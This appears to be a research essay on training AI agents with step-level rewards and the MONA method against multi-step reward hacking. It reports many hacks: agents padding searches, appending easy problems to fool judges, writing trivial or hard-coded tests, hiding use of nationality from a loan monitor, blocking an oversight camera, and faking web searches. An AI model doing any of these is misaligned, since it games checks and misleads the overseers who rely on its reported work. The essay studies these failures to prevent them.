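Once the outcomes arrive, the firm could use them to check the judge. If candidates chosen in highly rated rollouts succeed 20 percentage points more often than those chosen in poorly rated ones, about 50 outcomes from each group would be enough to detect the difference. This would show that the judge is useful overall, but not which kinds of step it gets wrong. Retraining the judge on the outcomes could correct some of those errors, but it would also bring back any flaws in how the firm measures success. A judge trained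 to predict 90-day sales, for instance, might learn to favour candidates who press customers into purchases they later regret.

VPR shows that an agent can learn well without seeing an outcome, but its solvers could calculate the consequences of each move, which a judge of hiring decisions would have to forecast. The τ²-bench experiment is closer to the hiring case because its reference actions came from a fallible model. However, its tasks were short, and a general-purpose model already had a good deal of the knowledge they required.

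### When there is no outcome at all

No later event may ever show whether a literature review or policy report was good. Researchers have increasingly used rubrics in place of outcomes for such tasks, but these usually grade the finished text. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) trains models to write long documents by having another model answer a list of questions from the finished document. The reward depends on the share of questions answered correctly. If the second model correctly answers 8 of 10 questions from a report on vaccine safety, the report scores 0.8, regardless of the steps taken to write it.

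Zhang and colleagues describe several related methods. Rubrics as Rewards writes separate criteria for each task, so that reinforcement learning can work without a verifiable answer. Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors grades responses to open-ended tasks against structured criteria. GEAR accounts for dependencies between criteria, so a report doesn't get full credit for a conclusion if it hasn't established the facts the conclusion needs. These methods judge a response in more detail, but they are still closer to outcome supervision than to process supervision because they reward the finished work.

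Grading only the finished report has two disadvantages for long research tasks. The agent gets one score for a report that took 100 searches and readings, so the credit-assignment problem remains. The grader also can't see what the agent left out. If the agent found three studies that contradict its conclusion and omitted them, the report may still get full marks for clarity and citations. A judge who saw the searches could notice the omission.

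But judging the steps of open-ended work is also difficult. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) studied agents pursuing open-ended goals in the real world while a separate judge monitored their progress. It found that a better judge was not enough to make this supervision work. The main limitation was the judge's information, because the judge could mistake the agent's own account of its activity for progress. Giving the judge signals from external systems addressed that limitation. The experiment concerned agents in use, not in training, but a training judge that reads only the agent's messages would have the same limitation. To judge a literature review, it would need access to the papers themselves, not just the agent's summaries.

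It is also hard to tell whether training has worked. *The Horizon Gap* warns that the signals used to train and evaluate long-horizon agents may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If a rubric rewards the number of sources cited, an agent trained on it will probably cite more and score higher on a similar rubric, even if its reports are no more accurate. VPR avoided this problem by training on individual moves but evaluating the agent by the number of games it solved. For a literature review, a comparable test might be to have experts who didn't help write the rubric check the conclusions against papers the agent missed.

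## How do step-level rewards fail?

An agent can game step rewards even when each score looks reasonable by itself. Suppose a judge gives 0.1 for every search of the DeepChem code that looks useful, and a repair that passes the tests earns 1. An agent that runs twenty plausible but pointless searches earns 2, twice as much as one that goes straight to the bug and fixes it. A repair earns only as much as ten searches, so if it takes more than ten steps, an agent with a fixed number of steps earns more by spending them all on searches.

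*What Broke & Why* describes the same failure in web agents. When each web action earned its own reward, agents kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. If step rewards are given only in successful attempts, the agent again learns nothing early in training, because every attempt fails. The guide recommends rewarding progress only when a check of the page confirms it, and rewarding efficiency only when the attempt succeeds. A similar failure seems to have occurred in a released model. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by Jayjader, a forum commenter, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, and GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

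When this failure occurs, step reward and session length rise during training while the success rate stays flat or falls. A developer who plots only the total reward will miss it, because the total rises too.

### A bonus that can't be farmed

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which step bonuses are safe to add. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay a step from s to the next state s′ a bonus of

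F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. This bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever numbers Φ assigns. Without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added bonus carries that guarantee.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Over a session that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

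If the potential is zero once the session ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) regardless of what the agent did. This shifts every policy's value by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the search example, suppose the potential is 0.1 times the number of useful-looking searches so far, and γ is 1. Each search still earns 0.1, but the potential drops to zero when the session ends, so after twenty searches the agent loses 2 at the final step. Pointless searching now earns nothing overall, and a successful repair earns 1 however many searches came first. This works even though the potential is a poor measure of progress. A better potential would be 0 until the agent opens the faulty file and 0.1 afterward. The agent would then earn 0.1 for finding the file and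 nothing for opening it again.

Without discounting, the bonuses around any cycle of states must sum to zero, according to course slides from Brown University (2024). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps within the cycle may still earn positive bonuses. The theorem requires a task that never ends or one that ends in a state the agent can't leave, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. If the trainer omits the final deduction when a session reaches its 40-step limit, the agent keeps the 2 points from the twenty searches.

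### Why judges' scores usually lack this form

A judge normally rates the step itself. It might give a search 0.1 for looking sensible, and nothing later subtracts that 0.1. To get potential-based bonuses, the judge would have to rate the situation before and after each step, and the trainer would have to use the difference. Converting existing step scores into potential form is difficult. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a method for doing this with arbitrary step rewards, and a later finding that the conversion can itself change the best policy.

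iStar is a partial exception. In an account of the method under another name, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that its learned step rewards are potential-based. Their proof assumes that the second model has fitted the preferences between rollouts perfectly. It also concerns the sum of the step rewards in a session, whereas the trainer scores each step by its own reward.

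The theorem is also a problem for the safety argument. A bonus that can't change which policy is best can't make an agent prefer an honest repair to a trick that passes the tests. A judge who marks down the trick is useful because the scores do change which policy is best, which also means a mistaken judge can do harm. Where no outcome exists, the theorem has no original best policy to protect. Potential-based bonuses don't help approval-only training either, because they cancel only if the trainer credits earlier steps with later rewards.

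### An agent that kept looking

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. There were four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and a "Fine Cut" that added sound and transitions. Depending on the task, a program, a language model or both scored the finished edit. A different model scored each turn, giving +1 for new relevant information or a real improvement, 0 for routine operations and −1 for errors. Its input included the agent's actions and their results but not the agent's separate reasoning. The trainer compared each turn's score with scores for the same turn number in other attempts, then added the result to the GRPO score at half weight.

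| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per task | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and judge, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and judge, judge phased out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising while outcome scores fell after update 30 of 50. The agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for outcome-only training, and often ran out of turns before committing to an edit. It scored 0.482 at choosing shots, down from 0.657 before training and close to the 0.478 it would have scored by selecting every available shot.

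This failure differs slightly from the repeated searches, because the trainer credited each turn only with its own judge score, not with later ones. The scoring rules may explain it, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. If one attempt inspects a new frame at turn 30 while another saves its finished edit, the inspection may earn +1 and the save 0, because it is a routine file operation. Training would then favour inspecting over finishing at that turn. Crediting steps separately doesn't prevent this unless the judge also identifies when the agent should stop.

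Zhao and colleagues fixed this by keeping the judge's weight constant for 20 updates and then reducing it to zero over the next ten. This gave the best overall result, with almost all the improvement over outcome-only training coming from Fine Cut. On the other three kinds of task, the average was 0.568, against 0.559 for outcome-only training. Giving a whole attempt one score should work worst on Fine Cut, because its attempts were long and mixed good and bad turns more evenly than the others. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each version once and tested Fine Cut on only 26 tasks.

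The repair also depended on outcomes. Zhao and colleagues chose when to phase out the judge after seeing outcome scores fall in the failed run, and the last 20 updates used outcomes alone. Similarly, an older reward-shaping algorithm shrinks the bonus over time so that the final policy depends on the original reward. Both approaches require an outcome reward.

### Penalties for sound exploration

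A judge can also discourage steps that were worth trying but produced nothing. Suppose the DeepChem bug is equally likely to be in any of ten files, and an agent that finds the right file always repairs it, for a reward of 1. An agent that opens the files one by one will open 4.5 wrong files on average. If the judge deducts 0.25 for each, the agent's average reward is 1 − 4.5 × 0.25, or about −0.13. An agent that edits a random file without looking succeeds one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1. At any penalty above 0.2, guessing has a higher average reward than searching.

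Telling the judge how the attempt ended may make this worse. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained models to label the steps of mathematics solutions. They found that a labelling model that could see the correct answer tended to mark sound steps as wrong when the final answer was wrong, and flawed steps as right when the final answer was right. A judge trained on labels from repeated checks without the answer scored slightly higher on ProcessBench, at 67.5 out of 100 compared with 66.4.

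The warning signs are shorter sessions and less varied commands early in training, followed by poor results on held-out tasks that need investigation. Another of Zhao and colleagues' runs showed this pattern. It used self-distillation, with a teacher that received a suggestion for each turn, and no outcome reward. The student's attempts shrank from 42 turns to 12, the share in which it never looked at an image rose from 7% to 35%, and its score fell from 0.284 to 0.044. Excessively large updates may have caused the collapse, since the average gradient was 14 times as large as in a stable run with a different teacher. *What Broke & Why* favours such teacher signals because there is no learned scorer to game, provided the teacher is valid, but Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that a dense signal can ruin an agent without any gaming.

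### Fooling a judge, and outgrowing one

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a judge rewards plausible steps, a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Rahman and colleagues observed a cruder version of this when they used their 14-billion-parameter judges to train a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The model learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. The judge assessed the added problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, judges that checked each step of a solution before giving a verdict were awarding the maximum reward, while the model's accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

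The fix was a set of format rules that allowed exactly one answer and no text after it. Under these rules, the model trained with the best judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for RLVR. This is good evidence that a learned judge can replace reference answers in mathematics, but weaker evidence for step rewards, because the trainer used only the judge's final verdict and gave every token the same credit. Using the step labels helped in one version, which withheld positive credit from steps marked wrong and negative credit from steps marked right. Accuracy on three of the benchmarks rose from 41.1% to 44.0%.

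A program that checks steps can have the same weakness. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model for, among other things, writing longer reasoning about charts. In some cases the model padded its reasoning with generic instructions, such as "gather the data, then do the calculation." These failures came early, and some runs collapsed suddenly and never recovered. The fix was to introduce the length reward gradually, so that the model didn't learn to write long answers before it learned what to put in them.

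A fixed judge can become less accurate during training even if the agent isn't exploiting it. The judge was trained on text from earlier models, and the agent's behaviour moves further from that text with each update. Rahman and colleagues provide indirect evidence. As their model's solutions grew longer, the judge became less able to assess them and marked few steps as wrong. The judge's score on an old benchmark would not reveal this problem, so a developer would need to compare its verdicts with tests or human checks on fresh rollouts and track whether agreement declines.

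The natural remedy is to update the judge alongside the agent, as iStar does, but iStar needs a verdict on each rollout. Without one, someone has to judge new steps by hand. A more rigorous check on the judge is to return to the same point in a session, try a different step and see whether the result changes. Zhang treats judges' scores as proxies until a developer has calibrated them against this kind of evidence. He also warns that giving the model the same transcript is not enough to recreate that point, because files, web pages and other hidden conditions may have changed.

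A developer could show the judge the agent's reasoning as extra evidence, but training against that reasoning can make it less informative to overseers.

### What counts as one step?

Step rewards also depend on how the work is divided into steps, which an agent may be able to influence. In one version of Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the judge marked correct, and the rest came from the judge's final verdict. The model began breaking simple arithmetic into tiny steps. A problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training later took 39. If one step is wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps rises from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when every attempt gets the same verdict, even a difference of 0.01 can produce a full-sized update.

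Another version had the opposite effect: the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. This version divided each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution, then subtracted the average over all steps in the group. Suppose one correct solution has a single step and another has 20. The single step earns 1, and each of the 20 earns 0.05. The average over all 21 steps is about 0.095, so after the subtraction every step in the longer solution has a negative reward, even though all of them are correct.

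Rahman and colleagues countered both problems with penalties based on the number of steps. The warning sign is a step count that drifts up or down without any improvement in test accuracy. Commands are a more natural unit for agents, but an agent can still change where one step ends and the next begins. A software agent can put three searches on one command line or spread them over three turns, and each turn in Zhao and colleagues' work could contain several tool calls.

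### What step rewards cost

The human-labelled dataset that Lightman and colleagues used has about 67 step labels per problem, and a developer whose judge becomes outdated may have to pay for part of that labelling again. Rahman and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a model that checked each solution 16 times. Checking 64,000 solutions this way took about a million checks and produced some 63,000 training examples. The repeated checks improved the labels: on 75 solutions that the researchers marked themselves, the majority verdict agreed with them on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

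Judging during training costs even more. Zhao and colleagues called their judge three times for every ten turns, so a 60-turn attempt needs 18 calls. They aimed for 128 attempts per update, or about 2,300 calls if all were that long. A trainer who phases out the judge can skip these calls in the last 20 of 50 updates. DeepSeek also cited labelling costs, unclear step boundaries and exploitable judges among its reasons for dropping process reward models.

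### Are outcome checks any safer?

Defenders of step rewards can reply that agents exploit outcome checks too. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* gives the example of a coding agent that comments out a failing test. OpenAI reports that, over the course of some capabilities-focused training, o3 and later models increasingly reasoned about how they were being rewarded, graded or overseen. This kind of reasoning would help an agent find flaws in a test suite, though it does not prove exploitation.

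Rahman and colleagues' experiments partly support the reply. Training with a judge that gave only a verdict on the whole solution also collapsed, though not until about step 400. When they instead rewarded agreement with the majority of 16 attempts, training went well for 150 steps, until the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Training did not collapse when they compared answers with a reference. Whether the model could influence its scoring standard mattered most in these experiments. A fixed reference answer is hard to influence, while a learned judge is vulnerable whether it scores a step or a whole solution.

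Tasks with no measurable outcome offer no such reference. Some warning signs would still be visible, such as unfinished attempts, repeated commands and a drifting step count. But in the case of the appended problems, the judge's scores would have looked like rapid progress, and someone would have had to read the solutions to find out that it wasn't.

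## Can an agent be trained without rewarding distant outcomes?

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is the worked-out version of approval-only training, designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking that no overseer notices. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed it at Google DeepMind, count a hack as multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. For example, an agent might plan to write weak tests and later pass them with careless code. The weak tests earn nothing until some code passes them, and the careless code fails unless the tests are weak.

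### Where the foresight comes from

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow. MONA credits a step only with its own reward and the overseer's forecast of how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Both methods can produce agents that act with the future in mind, but agents trained with MONA learn this foresight from the overseer's forecasts rather than from actual results, which include some that nobody expected. MONA therefore reinforces a step only as far as the overseer can recognize its benefit.

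The method requires few changes to standard training. The trainer runs complete attempts as usual, splits each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adds the forecast to each step's reward, and then applies a standard update.

In a made-up example based on Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, an agent writes tests and then writes code. Its reward is a tenth of the tests' rating plus the share of tests the code passes. Thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the code passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the code passes them all. The total reward is 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 with thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA updates the test-writing step by comparing only 0.09 with 0.08, so it favours thorough tests.

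A developer could get the same result from ordinary training by giving the test rating more weight. In this example, the weight would have to be more than 4, which is forty times its original value. The right weight depends on how much an agent can gain later from weak tests, which a developer who hasn't thought of the hack won't know.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the quantity that training maximises. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, such an incentive requires a chain of arrows from the agent's action, through the thing it would control, to a reward that counts towards that action.

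In ordinary training, such chains run from step 12 of a repair through every later state to every later reward, but in MONA they stop at the reward and forecast for step 12, because only those count. The theorem is that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the overseer's forecast, but not any later state or reward. An agent in ordinary training has an incentive to control those later states and rewards too.

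The agent can therefore still gain by making a step look more useful than it is. The theorem also concerns the incentives that training creates, but a model may have picked up a tendency to hack elsewhere. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, agreed that the work mostly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards, rather than bad behaviour that a model already had.

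A short-horizon agent could also find a hack by luck, because the step that sets it up might happen to be the one the overseer likes best. Farquhar and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, so a shorter horizon doesn't always mean less reward. Because of such cases, they could not prove that short horizons rule out any particular class of hacks. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than optimising for one, which seems reasonable, since a hack that works in the real world usually takes several deliberate steps.

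### Tests and loans

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. Each task had only two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same step ratings and differed only in whether training passed the second step's reward back to the first.

In the coding experiment, the agent gets a short Python problem, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles. It writes ten tests, and another copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct. The rating instructions don't mention whether the tests cover the problem well. The agent then writes code, and its reward is the fraction of its own tests that the code passes, minus a penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty independent tests.

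Over ten runs of each method, agents trained the ordinary way earned more training reward than MONA's agents, but their code did worse on the independent tests. They learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made the tests trivial to pass. MONA's agents also tried hacking strategies during training, but MONA did not reinforce those strategies.

The size of MONA's improvement is hard to interpret. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. Some of the gain may therefore be Gemini returning to its normal ability. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative because both methods started from the same instructions.

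In the loan experiment, the agent summarises a made-up application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. It should ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor deducts up to 1 point if the summary refers to it. A decision earns 1 point if it matches the records and −1 if it doesn't. The researchers built the records so that nationality predicts the right decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

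Over five runs, agents trained with MONA reached roughly this maximum. Ordinarily trained agents scored above it, which is possible only by using nationality, even though their summaries almost never triggered the monitor. In a check that changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed about the same.

In both experiments, ordinary training included a judge who scored the intermediate step. Those scores did not stop the agent from learning the multi-step hack while training still passed the final reward back to earlier steps.

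### How much did the approval contribute?

MONA removes the reward for setting up a hack, but it doesn't automatically reward doing the step well. If the rater cares only about correctness, Filan argued, trivial tests score as well as thorough ones and are the shortest to write. Filan asked Lindner why MONA's agents didn't write trivial tests.

Lindner answered that the model doesn't tend to write trivial tests before training, and that MONA gives it no incentive to start. He also thought the rater probably scored fuller tests slightly higher, although its instructions covered only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so it is unclear how much of the result depended on that difference in scoring.

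The loan experiment raises the same question. The monitor gives no credit for useful content, so a blank summary would have scored as well as an informative one. MONA's agents presumably kept writing informative summaries because the model already did so and nothing in training discouraged it. A long task may require steps that the agent doesn't already take, and it would then have to learn them from the forecasts.

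Lindner defended the rater's preference as realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. He argued that the overseer only needs to rate an odd step slightly below an honest one, without working out what the odd step is for. This requires much less of the overseer than detecting the hack. It could still fail if the set-up for a hack looks like ordinary good work. For example, an agent might choose between two reasonable designs, one of which happens to be easier to exploit later.

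### Longer horizons and noisier forecasts

The remaining experiment used a small grid world, where longer plans are possible. An agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole in the corner of a 4 × 4 grid. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in, so the agent should get the reward only once. But there are two boxes, and the agent can get both into the hole if it first blocks the camera with one of them.

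Farquhar and colleagues calculated perfect forecasts from a policy that does the task as intended, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied the *optimisation horizon*, which is the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. With a horizon of three, training would adjust step 12 to increase

r₁₂ + γr₁₃ + γ²r₁₄ + (the forecast from that point on).

A horizon of one is MONA, and a horizon as long as the game is ordinary reinforcement learning.

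With perfect forecasts and a horizon of one, the agent did the task as intended, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. With noisy forecasts, the agent often failed at the task when its horizon was short, and it needed a longer one to perform well. Even with heavy noise, though, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

Without any forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy forecasts did. This fits the intended design, in which the short horizon prevents the hack and the forecasts make the agent competent at the task.

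The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a modified grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Real developers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend estimating it conservatively.

Another test used a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization, the method that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. The network started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as the network needed to learn the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering it. However, the forecasts in this test were perfect and came from a complete solution to the grid, and nobody has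 such a solution for a software repair.

### When the approval comes from the outcome

A developer who lacks good forecasts might try to calculate them from results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. After the agent wrote each summary, a frozen model (one no longer being trained) made the loan decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the agent's own later reward was never credited to the summary step.

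Multi-step reward hacking returned. When the researchers changed an applicant's nationality, the decisions changed too.

This happens because conveying nationality can raise the approval for a summary by as much as 0.6. The frozen model can average a reward of at most 0.4 if the summary conveys nothing about nationality, but could average 1 if the summary conveys it perfectly. The agent therefore has a reason to cooperate with the frozen model, though not with its own later self. In terms of the theorem, a chain of arrows again runs from the summary, through the loan decision, to a reward that counts.

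The grid-world forecasts also took outcomes into account, but this did no harm. They used a corrected reward, which subtracts a point for the second box, and assumed that a well-behaved policy would make the remaining moves. The loan approval used the flawed reward, which reinforces using nationality. A developer who had the corrected reward could train on it directly, so in practice outcome-based approval will usually contain the flaw.

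Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table describes each way and its main remaining problem.

| What the overseer does | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the step would help | Rejects good steps that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | The agent can make a step look more useful than it is |
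| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will earn reward and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
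| Has the agent finish the real task and uses the result | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used predictions made without watching what the agent did next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to often be the right choice, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. The prediction market poses a less obvious danger. Traders who spotted nationality in a loan summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why the price had risen.

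### What follows for outcome-derived step credit

Math-Shepherd scores a step by finishing the solution several times from that point, which is very close to the procedure that brought hacking back in the loan experiment. Training on each step separately would not make this method safe, because each step's score already depends on the later result.

Most current methods for training agents step by step also credit earlier steps with later rewards. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a step's return is the discounted sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the rollout. GiGPO, which compares choices made in the same situation, calculates returns this way.

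*AttnSR* (2026) instead divides the credit by using the model's attention, the internal weights that link each part of a text to earlier parts, to estimate which steps mattered for the final response. It then reinforces those steps if the reward at the last step is above a running average and discourages them if it is below. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, the method improved results at every checkpoint and needed 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. The gain may well be real, but if the final step succeeds through a trick, the method would also reinforce the steps that prepared it.

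MONA therefore imposes two separate conditions. Training must not pass later rewards back, and the score for a step must not depend on what the step led to. A method that meets only one of them leaves a route by which a later reward can reinforce an earlier step:

| Method | Step score uses the outcome? | Later rewards passed back? |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary training with a step judge, as in the loan experiment | No | Yes |
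| Myopic training with approval from a frozen model's result | Yes | No |
| MONA with forecasts | No | No |

Some independent evidence suggests that adding up later step scores encourages reward hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports work that identified the summing as a primary cause of hacking when a process reward model scores the steps. Replacing the sum of future rewards with their minimum substantially reduced the problem. If three remaining steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.2. Padding the attempt with another step that scores 0.9 raises the sum to 2.9 but leaves the minimum at 0.2.

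Taking the minimum score reduces hacking through padding but protects less well against planning. An agent can still gain from an early step that raises its worst later score, for example by making the hardest test easier, so the change doesn't meet MONA's conditions.

The loan result comes from one small setting, so applying it to outcome-derived step credit is an inference. The task had two steps, the researchers built the loophole into it, and they tried only one form of outcome-based approval. The experiment shows that hacking can return, but not how often it would on realistic tasks. If the DeepChem tests are thorough and the agent can't edit them, it may have little to exploit, and using outcomes may do no harm. The published comparisons of GiGPO, iStar and similar methods measured task success, so they don't show whether more precise credit makes agents learn multi-step hacks faster.

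### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA doesn't protect against a hack that an agent can complete in a single step. Some agents in the coding experiment wrote code that only listed the expected answer to each test. According to Lindner, this happened more often in ordinary training than in MONA, though he didn't know why.

The length penalty suppressed the special-casing. It subtracts 0.002 points for each character of code, so adding ten special cases of 40 characters each would subtract 0.8, most of the 1 point available for passing every test. The penalty is crude, since it subtracts the same amount for 400 characters of legitimate code, but it shows how a developer can deal with a hack that is visible in one place.

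Such hacks are common in current agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists hard-coding answers to automated tests among the ways agents often cheat. MONA would not prevent this unless the overseer marked down the hard-coded answers.

Farquhar and colleagues still regard the method as progress because single steps are easier to check. Ten steps give an agent more ways to mislead an overseer than one does, and can lead to situations no human has seen before. The researchers recommend making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own.

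For software agents, this means limiting what one command may contain. An agent that can submit a long script could write weak tests and the code that passes them in the same command, which turns a two-step hack into a one-step hack. The theorem would then give no protection, and preventing the hack would depend on whether the overseer read the whole script.

Filan raised a deeper objection, which he credits to a 2020 post by Richard Ngo. An agent can exploit the overseer's forecast of how the task will go. Suppose an agent is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, expects a book that will sell well, and approves, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda. Each later paragraph could win approval in the same way, so the agent could carry out a long harmful plan despite myopic training.

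*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, acknowledges that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval, but expects myopic training to leave it much less scope to do so. This is plausible because the agent has to win approval for each step as it takes it, whereas ordinary training can reinforce a plan whose early steps looked pointless or strange, as long as the plan succeeds in the end. The argument is weakest when the agent is much better at persuasion than its overseer is at forecasting.

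### Later tests

Little experimental work has followed up on MONA since Farquhar and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Heath (2026) returned to the grid world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and checked the original result against the researchers' released data, without repeating the full neural-network training. In those data, agents given ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

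Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to hacking. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In his best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to hack, as Heath points out. His best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from, which an overseer who can't recognise a hack couldn't supply.

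No published test of MONA seems to cover language tasks of more than two steps, or to compare it with GRPO on a standard benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. Protection against reward hacking may matter most on longer tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, suggests that hacking may become more pronounced when an agent can exploit the reward through a sequence of actions, but leaves multi-turn training for future work.

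The closest evidence on longer tasks comes from VPR, which scores moves with a solver and also passes no later reward back to earlier moves. It trained a model to solve 40-step Sudoku puzzles far better than GRPO did, so myopic updates can work at that length when the step scores are accurate. But the solver made no mistakes and the puzzles had no loophole to exploit, so the experiment could not test whether myopic training prevents reward hacking over 40 steps.

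## How much capability would such training give up?

An agent trained with MONA never learns good steps whose value the overseer can't foresee. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a highly capable agent trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. David Lindner thinks such agents could become much better researchers than he is. Neither has much data to support his view, and Heath's training runs were too short to show how much capability the method gives up.

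### An employee who expects the world to end

The proposal Byrnes was assessing, which he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, is essentially MONA under an older name. The agent thinks in a sealed environment, without internet access or contact with people, and then proposes a step in the outside world, such as sending an email. Occasionally an auditor pauses the work and rates the proposal before anyone carries it out. The trainer uses that rating to update only the thinking the agent has done since its previous step.

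Byrnes compares the agent to an employee who believes, while writing every email, that the world will end just before they press Send, and that the boss will then judge them on that email alone. An ordinary employee who doesn't care about a project still expects to see the boss next week, but this one has no reason to help the project except where the boss can tell that an email would help.

The auditor therefore has to rate a good proposal above a thousand or a million others that look much the same, not just confirm that it is good, because nothing else in the training favours it.

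### What the auditor can't see

In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent designing an aircraft proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. To tell whether this is an excellent question or a pointless one, the auditor would need to know a lot about metallurgy, aerospace engineering and the current state of the design, which she, unlike the agent, hasn't worked on from the start. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the auditor had done it herself, unless each audit comes close to repeating the work so far. If audits were that thorough, one at a random point would repeat half the project on average, so 1,000 audits would take as much work as doing the project 500 times.

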